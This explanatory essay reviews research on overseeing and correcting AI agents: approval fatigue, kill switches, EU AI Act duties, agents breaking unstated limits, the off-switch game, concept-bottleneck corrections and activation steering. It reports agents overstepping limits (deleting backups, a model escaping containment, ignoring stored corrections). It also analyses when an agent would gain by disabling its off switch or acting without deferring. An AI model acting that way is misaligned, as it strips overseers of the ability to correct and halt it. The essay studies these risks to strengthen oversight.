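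The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of these commands. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught just six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work was at risk. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the check missed 11 per cent of the commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

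Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission. They may reject a good plan because they want something different. Still, a plan lets them judge the whole approach, while a request to run one command may make little sense on its own.

Experienced users also rely less on approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Over a similar span, user interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. This is some evidence against the idea that agents displace human oversight, although it doesn't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

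Users can need different explanations depending on why they interrupt an agent. In 32 per cent of cases, they supplied missing technical information or a correction, so they had some idea of how to fix the problem. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without understanding why.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help with approval fatigue, but argue that explanations work only if the reader is attentive, and can make a tired reader more trusting. They also suggest changing the work itself, so that overseers review related actions together, take regular breaks, and record an opinion before seeing the agent's. A company could also plant known errors to check whether its overseers are paying attention, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

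In the shop, the agent could automatically pay valid requests from the last 30 days and collect the late ones for the support worker to review together. For each late request, she would see the order and the policy and decide before reading the agent's recommendation. She would then make perhaps ten careful decisions a day instead of clicking through hundreds of routine ones.

### Actions that nobody can take back

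Careful review matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, but few enough for people to concentrate on. Claude classified each action without seeing what came before or after it, though whether someone can undo an action often depends on that context. For example, a company can recover from a deleted database if it has a backup, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too.

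A company can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the shop's system holds each payment for ten minutes before sending it, the support worker can cancel a wrong refund without asking the bank or the customer for the money back. To do this, she needs only a list of pending payments and a reason to doubt one of them.

When an agent does harm repeatedly, the total also depends on how quickly people can stop it. If it makes $r$ harmful actions a minute, the number before it stops is roughly

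$$r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}})$$

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all the work that models do on OpenAI's research infrastructure, including training and evaluation. It is designed to stop the models' output if it breaks down, so that they don't keep running when operators can't halt them.

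The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to intervene. Suppose the shop's agent pays one wrong refund a minute, and the staff notice after two hours and take ten minutes to decide to halt it. By then the agent has paid about 130 wrong refunds, and a halt that takes 35 seconds adds at most one more. Noticing sooner would prevent far more of them. OpenAI has connected Control Room to systems that monitor its models for misbehaviour, which should shorten the time before a halt.

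Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. If the agent has paid for the kettle but not yet recorded the payment, a colleague who takes over may pay again. A person needs very little information to stop an agent, but needs a record of finished and unfinished actions before anyone resumes the work.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The article also calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

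Several of these requirements call for controls that a company can build and test. Alertness is harder to ensure, because an overseer who has a stop button and clear explanations may still approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules include little about whether overseers can realistically meet them. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to conflict with the shortcuts that developers use to save time.

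The requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm VdA says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the high-risk areas. The shop's refund agent doesn't obviously belong to any of them. If the shop also used an agent to choose among job applicants, the shop would probably have to meet the December 2027 deadline, and whoever oversaw that agent would need the power to overrule it.

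## Correcting the goal an agent pursues

If the manager of the kitchen-goods shop pauses her agent, the late refunds stop, but they begin again when she restarts it because the agent still does whatever closes a complaint soonest. To correct that, she has to find out what goal the agent is pursuing and replace it. The agent's own account of its goal may be false, and its behaviour can fit more than one goal. For example, an agent trained for speed and an agent trained to please customers would both refund every upset customer.

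An agent that learns from people has the same difficulty in reverse, since it must infer what people want from their behavior. Robotics researchers have defined this problem precisely.

### What demonstrations leave open

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee by guiding its arm across a cluttered table several times. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Afterwards, the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

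The robot is trying to learn a reward function that adds up the features of a movement, each multiplied by a weight:

$$R = \theta \cdot \phi = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Here $\phi$ lists features such as the cup's angle and its distance from the laptop, and $\theta$ lists how much each one matters to the person. The usual methods give a feature little weight if it varies a lot between demonstrations. But a person who cares about the laptop may still vary the cup's distance from it because they have too much else to think about.

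To allow for this, Merker and colleagues also give each feature a level of attention, $\beta_i$. The probability that the person demonstrates a particular movement $\tau$ is then

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Attention ($\beta$) and importance ($\theta$) appear only as a product. If the laptop matters a great deal to one person ($\theta = 5$) but they don't attend to it ($\beta = 0$), the product is 0. It is also 0 if another person attends to the laptop fully but doesn't care about it ($\theta = 0$). Both people would give the same kind of demonstration, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching more demonstrations unless something changes what they attend to.

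### Naming the feature that a person may have missed

The method that Merker and colleagues propose has six steps:

1. A language model picks out the features that people would probably care about. This removes distractions such as the distance to a fork.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it. Without them, there would be no way to say whether a spread of 20 centimetres is large compared with a spread of 5 degrees.
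4. It works out which set of neglected features would best explain the variation. With four features, there are 16 possible sets.
5. It names the neglected features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It learns from both sets of demonstrations. The new ones count mainly as evidence about the features it named, and the old ones mainly as evidence about the rest.

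In simulations, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five new demonstrations. It learned the right reward faster when it asked about the feature it had identified as neglected than when it asked about features chosen at random. The gain depended on the feature; for example, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height above the table often kept the cup low anyway, so there was little to correct.

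### What happened when people taught a real robot

Simulated teachers always attend to the feature they are asked about, but real people may not. Merker and colleagues therefore had 12 people each teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first carried the cup the way it had learned to, or named the feature it was uncertain about. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best movements in their test set.

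| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, which was small, at about 2 per cent of the range. Its advantage over the other two was statistically significant. The differences in workload could easily have been due to chance, and people had no clear favourite. Some liked watching the robot because it gave them a specific movement to fix, although after watching they often misidentified what was wrong.

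In the explanation condition, but not the other two, the robot also gave the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about one feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the explained demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the robot used the demonstrations rather than from better demonstrations.

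This makes the study weak evidence that explanations make people better teachers, but the explanation can still help the robot learn. A robot that has asked about the laptop has good reason to treat the next demonstration as being about the laptop, while one that only asked for another demonstration would have to guess.

Two aspects of the design also favoured the explanation. The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen the gap in advance. A real system would sometimes name the wrong one, and then give the wrong evidence extra weight. The researchers also told everyone beforehand that all four features mattered, so the study didn't test whether an explanation can distinguish someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who overlooked it.

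Even a correct explanation could mislead people. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the laptop, some people thought it was asking them to show a safe working distance and moved the cup closer to the laptop than before, while others kept the cup as far away as they could. The explanation identified a feature but not what the robot needed to know about it. Similarly, a loan applicant can learn from a ranking of features that debt matters, but not how much to repay. A better question would have been "Does it matter if I pass within 20 centimetres of the laptop?", which a person could answer without moving the arm.

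### Asking whether a difference should matter

An earlier method asks people this kind of question. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees only the crash and might think the coffee table caused it.

The owner demonstrates the task once. Software then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the owner did, and finds that the robot would have succeeded if the mug had been ceramic. This counterfactual explanation of the failure doesn't settle what the robot should do, because the owner may think of the glass object as a cup and not want it. The owner then tells the software whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration with mugs of many materials and trains the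 robot on all of them.

Peng and colleagues tested the explanations on 20 people, who each judged 12 failures in simulated tasks. People identified the cause significantly more often with the counterfactual than from the behaviour alone, and the gain was largest in the task with the most possible causes. They saw the failure before the counterfactual, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. When the goal depended on the feature in question, people correctly said so 79 per cent of the time.

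The robots also learned more efficiently from the better answers, but the researchers simulated this step. They trained the robots on correct or random answers in the proportions people had given, so nobody saw a robot improve from their own feedback. The method also needs a list of everything in the scene that might matter and a way to edit each item. A shop could edit the price or the tone of a complaint this way, but listing everything about a complaint that might influence an agent would be harder.

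### Limits that nobody wrote down

People usually tell a language-model agent what they want in words. This avoids some of the ambiguity of demonstrations, but instructions can also leave things out. To test what happens when they do, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder, then removed the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Five models ran the tasks, each with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it sees. The researchers always judged the results by the complete instructions.

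| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Someone will notice a missing goal because the result usually looks unfinished, but agents that are missing a limit finish as often as ever, and every finished run breaks the limit. The robot that carries the cup past the laptop fails in the same way, since the coffee still arrives. If the manager tells her agent to handle complaints but forgets to mention the 30-day limit, she will see a list of closed complaints and no sign of a problem.

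The figure of 4.7 per cent overstates how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the researchers gave the agents tools that broke the limits and did not tell them about the limits. In a fairer test, the instructions mentioned the limits but left their scope unclear, and agents kept to them in 46.6 per cent of runs.

### When an agent should ask

An agent could fill such gaps by asking. Huang and colleagues recorded when agents asked for information or permission, but nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. An agent can tell when it has no goal, and in that case the estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When the limits were missing, nothing prompted agents to ask about them, so they rarely asked and the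 rate rose only from 0 to 3.2 per cent.

How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with about 10 per cent with the other three harnesses. A company can therefore make its agent ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model. But it has to test the change, because switching from another harness to NullClaw raised one model's average success rate by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1.

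Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with information removed, used a language model to judge the questions agents asked a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent. Across all models, the share of trials in which the agent asked too little rose from 26 to 48 per cent when the agent went on to fail the task. An overseer who receives many needless questions may also stop reading them, as people do with requests for approval.

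Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 84 per cent of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a question should be one the user can answer. In that study, training a separate module to ask better questions about software tasks improved the agent's later work, although again with a simulated user. In the shop, the manager could easily say whether staff make exceptions for faulty goods, but she may not know which database field holds the purchase date.

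### Corrections that an agent remembers and still ignores

A correction saves little effort if the manager has to repeat it every week. Many agents therefore store what users tell them and look it up later. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested how much this helps. They collected 142 cases of an agent going against a correction, all from one person's work with coding agents. They used these cases to make 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files. Six models did the tasks, and the requests did not state the preferences.

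| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, written out | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, written out | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check on each | 70.1% |

Agents still broke almost half of the preferences when they were shown every rule, so forgetting was only part of the problem. Some repeated a rule in their plans but didn't follow it, and others put finishing the task ahead of it. Checking the work against each rule helped more than choosing which rules to show.

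Zhou and colleagues built a tool that turns corrections into rules of this kind. It decides whether a remark should apply beyond the current task, records where it applies and any exceptions, and compares it with existing rules. Where possible, it also writes a check and tests it on made-up examples before using it. In later tasks, the tool can block an action or send work back for revision. On one benchmark with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a learned preference in 55.5 per cent of rounds when it had the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2 per cent with the full tool. This is a clear improvement, but the failure rate is still far too high for a rule about payments.

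The tool would also need a change before the shop could use it, because it tells the agent to follow the user's current instructions over learned rules. That makes sense for a programmer who has changed her mind, but a refund agent's user is usually a customer, who shouldn't be able to cancel the manager's rule by asking for an exception.

### Changing the score

Instructions, questions and memory give an agent better information about what people want. They may be enough for the second shop's agent, which already tries to follow the policy, but the first shop still has to change its agent's score and retrain it.

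*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way for people to correct an agent's goal without writing a new score themselves. Training pauses at intervals so that a person can watch some of the agent's most successful runs, mark bad behaviour and give a reason, such as "changes lanes too often". The software turns one marked run into many examples by keeping the part that the reason refers to and varying the rest at random. A second model learns from these examples to predict what the person would mark, and the agent loses points for such behaviour in the next round of training.

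In this method, the person gives the machine an explanation, and so has to mark fewer runs. If the manager marked a refund and gave "paid without opening the policy" as her reason, the software could make more examples by varying the product, the price and the customer's tone. Without the reason, the agent might learn only to stop refunding kettles. Gajcin and colleagues report that their method corrected faulty scores in three simulated tasks. The agents were small programs that navigated a grid, drove on a motorway or managed stock, and fixed rules gave the feedback instead of a person. A language-model agent could therefore be much harder to correct.

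Before retraining, the manager would want to know whether the new score is flawed too. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, suggest showing people two runs that start from the same point, together with the reward each one receives. For the kettle, the agent might pay the customer in 50 seconds in one run, and open the policy and refuse after three minutes in the other. If the first run scores higher, the manager knows the score is wrong, even if she can't read the formula. In tests with a neural network in place of a person, the pairs helped the network predict the rewards for new runs, though not perfectly.

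### Whether an agent has a reason to accept correction

All of these methods assume that the agent lets people correct it. A capable agent might have a reason not to, since it can't achieve any goal while it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would do better not to disable its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the same reasoning covers any decision an agent could leave to a person, such as whether to pay a refund.

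In the game, the agent's goal is to do what is good for its overseer, but it is uncertain whether a particular action is good. It can take the action without consulting the overseer, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off. Being switched off has a payoff of 0.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the overseer and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

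$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

A perfect overseer allows the action only if it is good, so deferring to one is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The agent gains by waiting because it learns from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

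Real overseers make mistakes. If one decides wrongly with probability $e$, good actions go ahead with probability $1 - e$ and bad ones with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

$$0.6(1 - e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. An agent whose overseer is wrong 45 per cent of the time would get 1.5 by deferring, and would do better acting alone. If a good explanation reduced the overseer's errors to 20 per cent, the agent would get 4 by deferring. In this model, explanations that help overseers judge correctly also give the agent more reason to defer to them.

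The kind of mistake also matters, because only wrong refusals can make deferring worth less than acting. If an overseer approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, so the agent has no reason to get around the overseer. An explanation that made overseers more suspicious of good and bad actions by the same amount would weaken this agent's reason to defer, even though they would catch more of the bad actions.

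The agent's confidence also changes the result. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so it will act alone if the error rate is above 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But a designer can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

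A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, overseers are more likely to err when less is at stake. By its formula, someone who is wrong 27 per cent of the time about an action worth 10 points either way would be wrong 48 per cent of the time about an action worth 1 point. Deferring can also be a mistake. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

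### What the off-switch game leaves out

The game assumes that the agent's goal is to do what is good for its overseer. The first shop's agent doesn't meet this condition, and a refusal from the manager gives it no information about how to close complaints faster. Better explanations might help her make the right decision, but they would give this agent no reason to wait for her decision.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that even an agent with the right aim can fail to accept correction if its model of the reward, its idea of what people might want, is wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities, that its manager wants quick replies or that she wants polite ones. If she stops a refund that the agent is handling quickly and politely, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

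The game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. If asking the overseer loses the agent 1 point, the highest tolerable error rate in the example falls from 40 to 30 per cent. And it assumes that the overseer is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

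The most important objection for explanations is that the original off-switch game assumes the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less.

In one example, an assistant has code that would delete unwanted files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B. All six combinations of version and type are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

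| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to agree only on version 2. This plan is worth 1 on average. If she can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. She then knows that any request is about type B code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees otherwise. The average rises to 1.33, but she can no longer refuse type A code, even when it does harm.

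The new plan is better for her here because she and the assistant want the same thing. If the assistant's goal might be wrong, the plan would be bad for her, because she could no longer stop the assistant from running type A code. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send the person a message first can have the same effect. In some cases, adding one more possible message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. However, if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. The short explanations that agents usually give might therefore weaken their reason to defer, while a complete explanation would remove the problem.

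These results describe what an ideally rational agent would do, but companies build agents by training them, not by solving games. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a disagreement about what training produces. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make acceptance of correction stable, so that small errors correct themselves. Others worry that training could produce agents that protect whatever goal they already have. According to the paper, no result has settled the question yet. Until then, the shop has better reason to rely on a payment hold that the agent can't remove than on the agent's willingness to wait.

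## Correcting a model through its internal concepts

Most explanations reveal a problem that a person then has to fix by other means. For example, a manager who learns that her agent never opened the policy still has to change its instructions or permissions. In some systems, a person can make the correction by editing the explanation itself.

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues described an early version called explanatory debugging. A program sorts messages into folders and shows the user which words led to each decision and the weight of each. When the user changes a weight, the program sorts the messages again. Suppose the kitchen-goods shop sorted its complaints this way, and the word "gift" counted heavily towards the folder for suspected fraud. The support worker could lower that weight without knowing anything about machine learning.

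This works because the program really does combine word weights to reach its decision. A large neural network has no such short list to edit. One alternative is to let a person mark features that the model shouldn't rely on, and to penalise that reliance in training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i m_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the person marked feature $i$ as wrong and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output $f$ moves when that feature changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the shop's model took the customer's tone as an input and the manager marked it as wrong, training would push the model towards giving the same answer whatever the customer's tone. The model might still infer the tone from an unmarked feature, such as the number of exclamation marks. *Right for the Right Concept*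 (Stammer and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to concepts, so that a person can tell a model to ignore colour, for example.

### Overwriting a concept

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predict in two steps. The first step turns the input $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts $c$, and the second works out the answer $y$ from those scores:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

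To train one, developers need examples labeled with the correct concepts as well as the correct answers. Anyone using the model can then look at the concepts, overwrite a wrong one, and rerun the second step.

Suppose the shop trains such a model to decide on refunds. It has two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1: whether the request is late and whether the goods are faulty. The second step calculates

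$$\text{score} = 1 - 2 \times \text{late} + 2 \times \text{faulty}$$

and pays if the score is above 0. It therefore pays requests that arrive in time, and late ones if the goods are faulty.

A customer wants to return a working kettle after 47 days. The model misreads the date and scores "late" at 0.1 and "faulty" at 0. The total is 0.8, so the model is about to approve a refund. A support worker changes the "late" score to 1, which lowers the total to −1, so the model refuses the refund. She can make this correction without searching a trace or guessing how the model would respond to a new instruction. However, it applies only to this complaint, so she will have to correct the score again the next time the model misreads a date.

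### When a true correction gives a wrong answer

Overwriting a concept with its true value can make the answer worse. The simplest case is when two errors cancel out. Suppose another customer's kettle leaks, also after 47 days, and the model wrongly scores both concepts as 0. The total is 1, so it gives a refund, which happens to be right. If the support worker corrects only the date score, the total falls to −1 and the model refuses a refund it should give. She has to correct the fault score as well to bring the total back to 1.

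A less visible problem is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the shop pays late requests only after the faulty goods have come back. Neither concept records whether they have arrived, but the order does. Because training rewards correct answers, the model learns to include this information in the score for "faulty". A leaking kettle that has come back gets 0.9, and one that hasn't gets 0.4. For late requests the totals are 0.8 and −0.2, so the model decides both cases correctly. Then the support worker sees a 0.4 for a kettle she knows is leaking and changes it to 1. The total rises to 1, and the shop pays for a kettle it hasn't received.

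*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy beyond the best a predictor could reach from the true concepts alone. If half of the leaking kettles have come back, someone who knew only that a request was late and the goods faulty could get at most 50 per cent of these cases right. The shop's model gets them all right, so the other 50 percentage points must come from leaked information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which a model reached high accuracy through concepts that had no bearing on the answer.

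In this example, forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 would leave no room for extra information in the scores, but the model could then no longer distinguish the returned kettles from the others. Adding a third concept, "returned", would be better. Developers can't list everything that matters, though, so many newer models have an extra unlabeled channel for whatever the concepts miss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if, roughly, the extra channel holds everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can raise a model's error by any amount, even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting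 both conditions.

They also measured the problem on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using concepts that describe each bird's appearance. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. An existing training method, which rewards good answers when all the concepts are correct, made full correction safe on average. Yet 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through at least one point where the average error was higher than with no correction. This matters because an overseer will probably check only a few of the 50 concepts.

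Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty to training for any single correction that makes things worse:

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4 per cent and the average worst harm fell by 92.6 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The remaining 51.4 per cent sounds worse than it is, because it counts any rise in error, however small. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is also the situation in which developers are most tempted to add an unlabelled channel.

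### Concepts inside a language model

A language model has to represent far more than a list of 50 bird features. *Chat-CBM* (2025) keeps a concept model for images but uses an ordinary language model for the second step, which reads the concepts as text. A user can then add or remove concepts as well as correct their scores. In the shop, the support worker could add "the kettle has not come back yet".

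Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the concepts into the language model itself. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on text that software had labelled with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model outputs a word, its internal state passes through a layer that splits it into named concepts, concepts the model learned on its own, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is the exact sum of the contributions from these three parts. To limit leakage, for at least half of the initial training the developers fed the layer the true concepts instead of the model's estimates.

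The model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a modest loss in performance for a readable model. But the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, so some of the concepts behind an answer have no label a person could read.

A person can also control the model by adding a concept to its internal state or subtracting it. After the initial training, Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts, scoring the text from 0 to 2. Adding a concept brought it out more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much the researchers added. Madsen and colleagues attributed both problems to the lack of such additions in the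 initial training, and they included them in a later training phase. Even if a model uses a concept and people can read it, changing that concept may be a poor way to control the model unless the model was trained to respond to such changes.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

Most language models have no built-in concept layer, so researchers look for concepts after training. At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. Activation steering adds another list, $v$, while the model is running:

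$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ stands for a concept, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push along it. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. A simple way to find $v$ is to average the internal states over replies in which the agent keeps to the refund policy, do the same for replies in which it gives way, and subtract one average from the other. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when someone switches it off.

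Another source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from many thousands. Software then gives each feature a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". This appeals to overseers because the list of active features would serve as an explanation, and they could turn each feature up or down separately.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well such dials work. They took 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, and tried to make the models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

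$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{relevance} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer rated 0 on any of the three scores 0, so a method can't do well by repeatedly mentioning bridges while ignoring the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| A direction learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
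| A difference of averages | 0.239 |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Asking for the concept in words worked best, followed by retraining the model on examples (fine-tuning). The direction given by the difference of averages was much less effective at changing what the model wrote, although it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept. A direction can therefore be an excellent explanation of what a model is representing without being a good way to correct its output.

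### What has improved since AxBench

Part of the gap between steering and prompting came from how researchers chose and trained the directions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced RePS, which trains directions on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The model is rewarded for preferring the answer with the concept when the steering is on, and the answer without it when the steering is reversed. RePS substantially narrowed the gap. Models steered with it also resisted users' attempts to talk them out of suppressing a concept, which often succeeded when the suppression relied only on a prompt.

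Sparse autoencoders also did better with more careful labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) picked features by checking when they were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, but not as well as prompting. They point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts. Still, they call steering a form of controlled damage and see more use for it in research than in products.

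By October 2026, some steering methods had scored higher than prompting on AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured a much wider range of side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The table gives some of the paper's results for the smaller model, as changes on scales from 0 to 2.

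| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, which adjusts its strength word by word | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| A difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR would be a reasonable choice for someone who needs a strong effect and can tolerate some irrelevant answers. Users can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, whereas they can change a prompt only by rewording it.

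All these comparisons measure how well a method gets a model to write about a given topic. Making an agent stop paying late refunds is a different task, and methods may rank differently on it.

### What else steering changes

A direction for one concept usually overlaps with others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 measurements of behaviour that the steering wasn't meant to affect. Of these, 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84.3 per cent of the sum of the squared changes.

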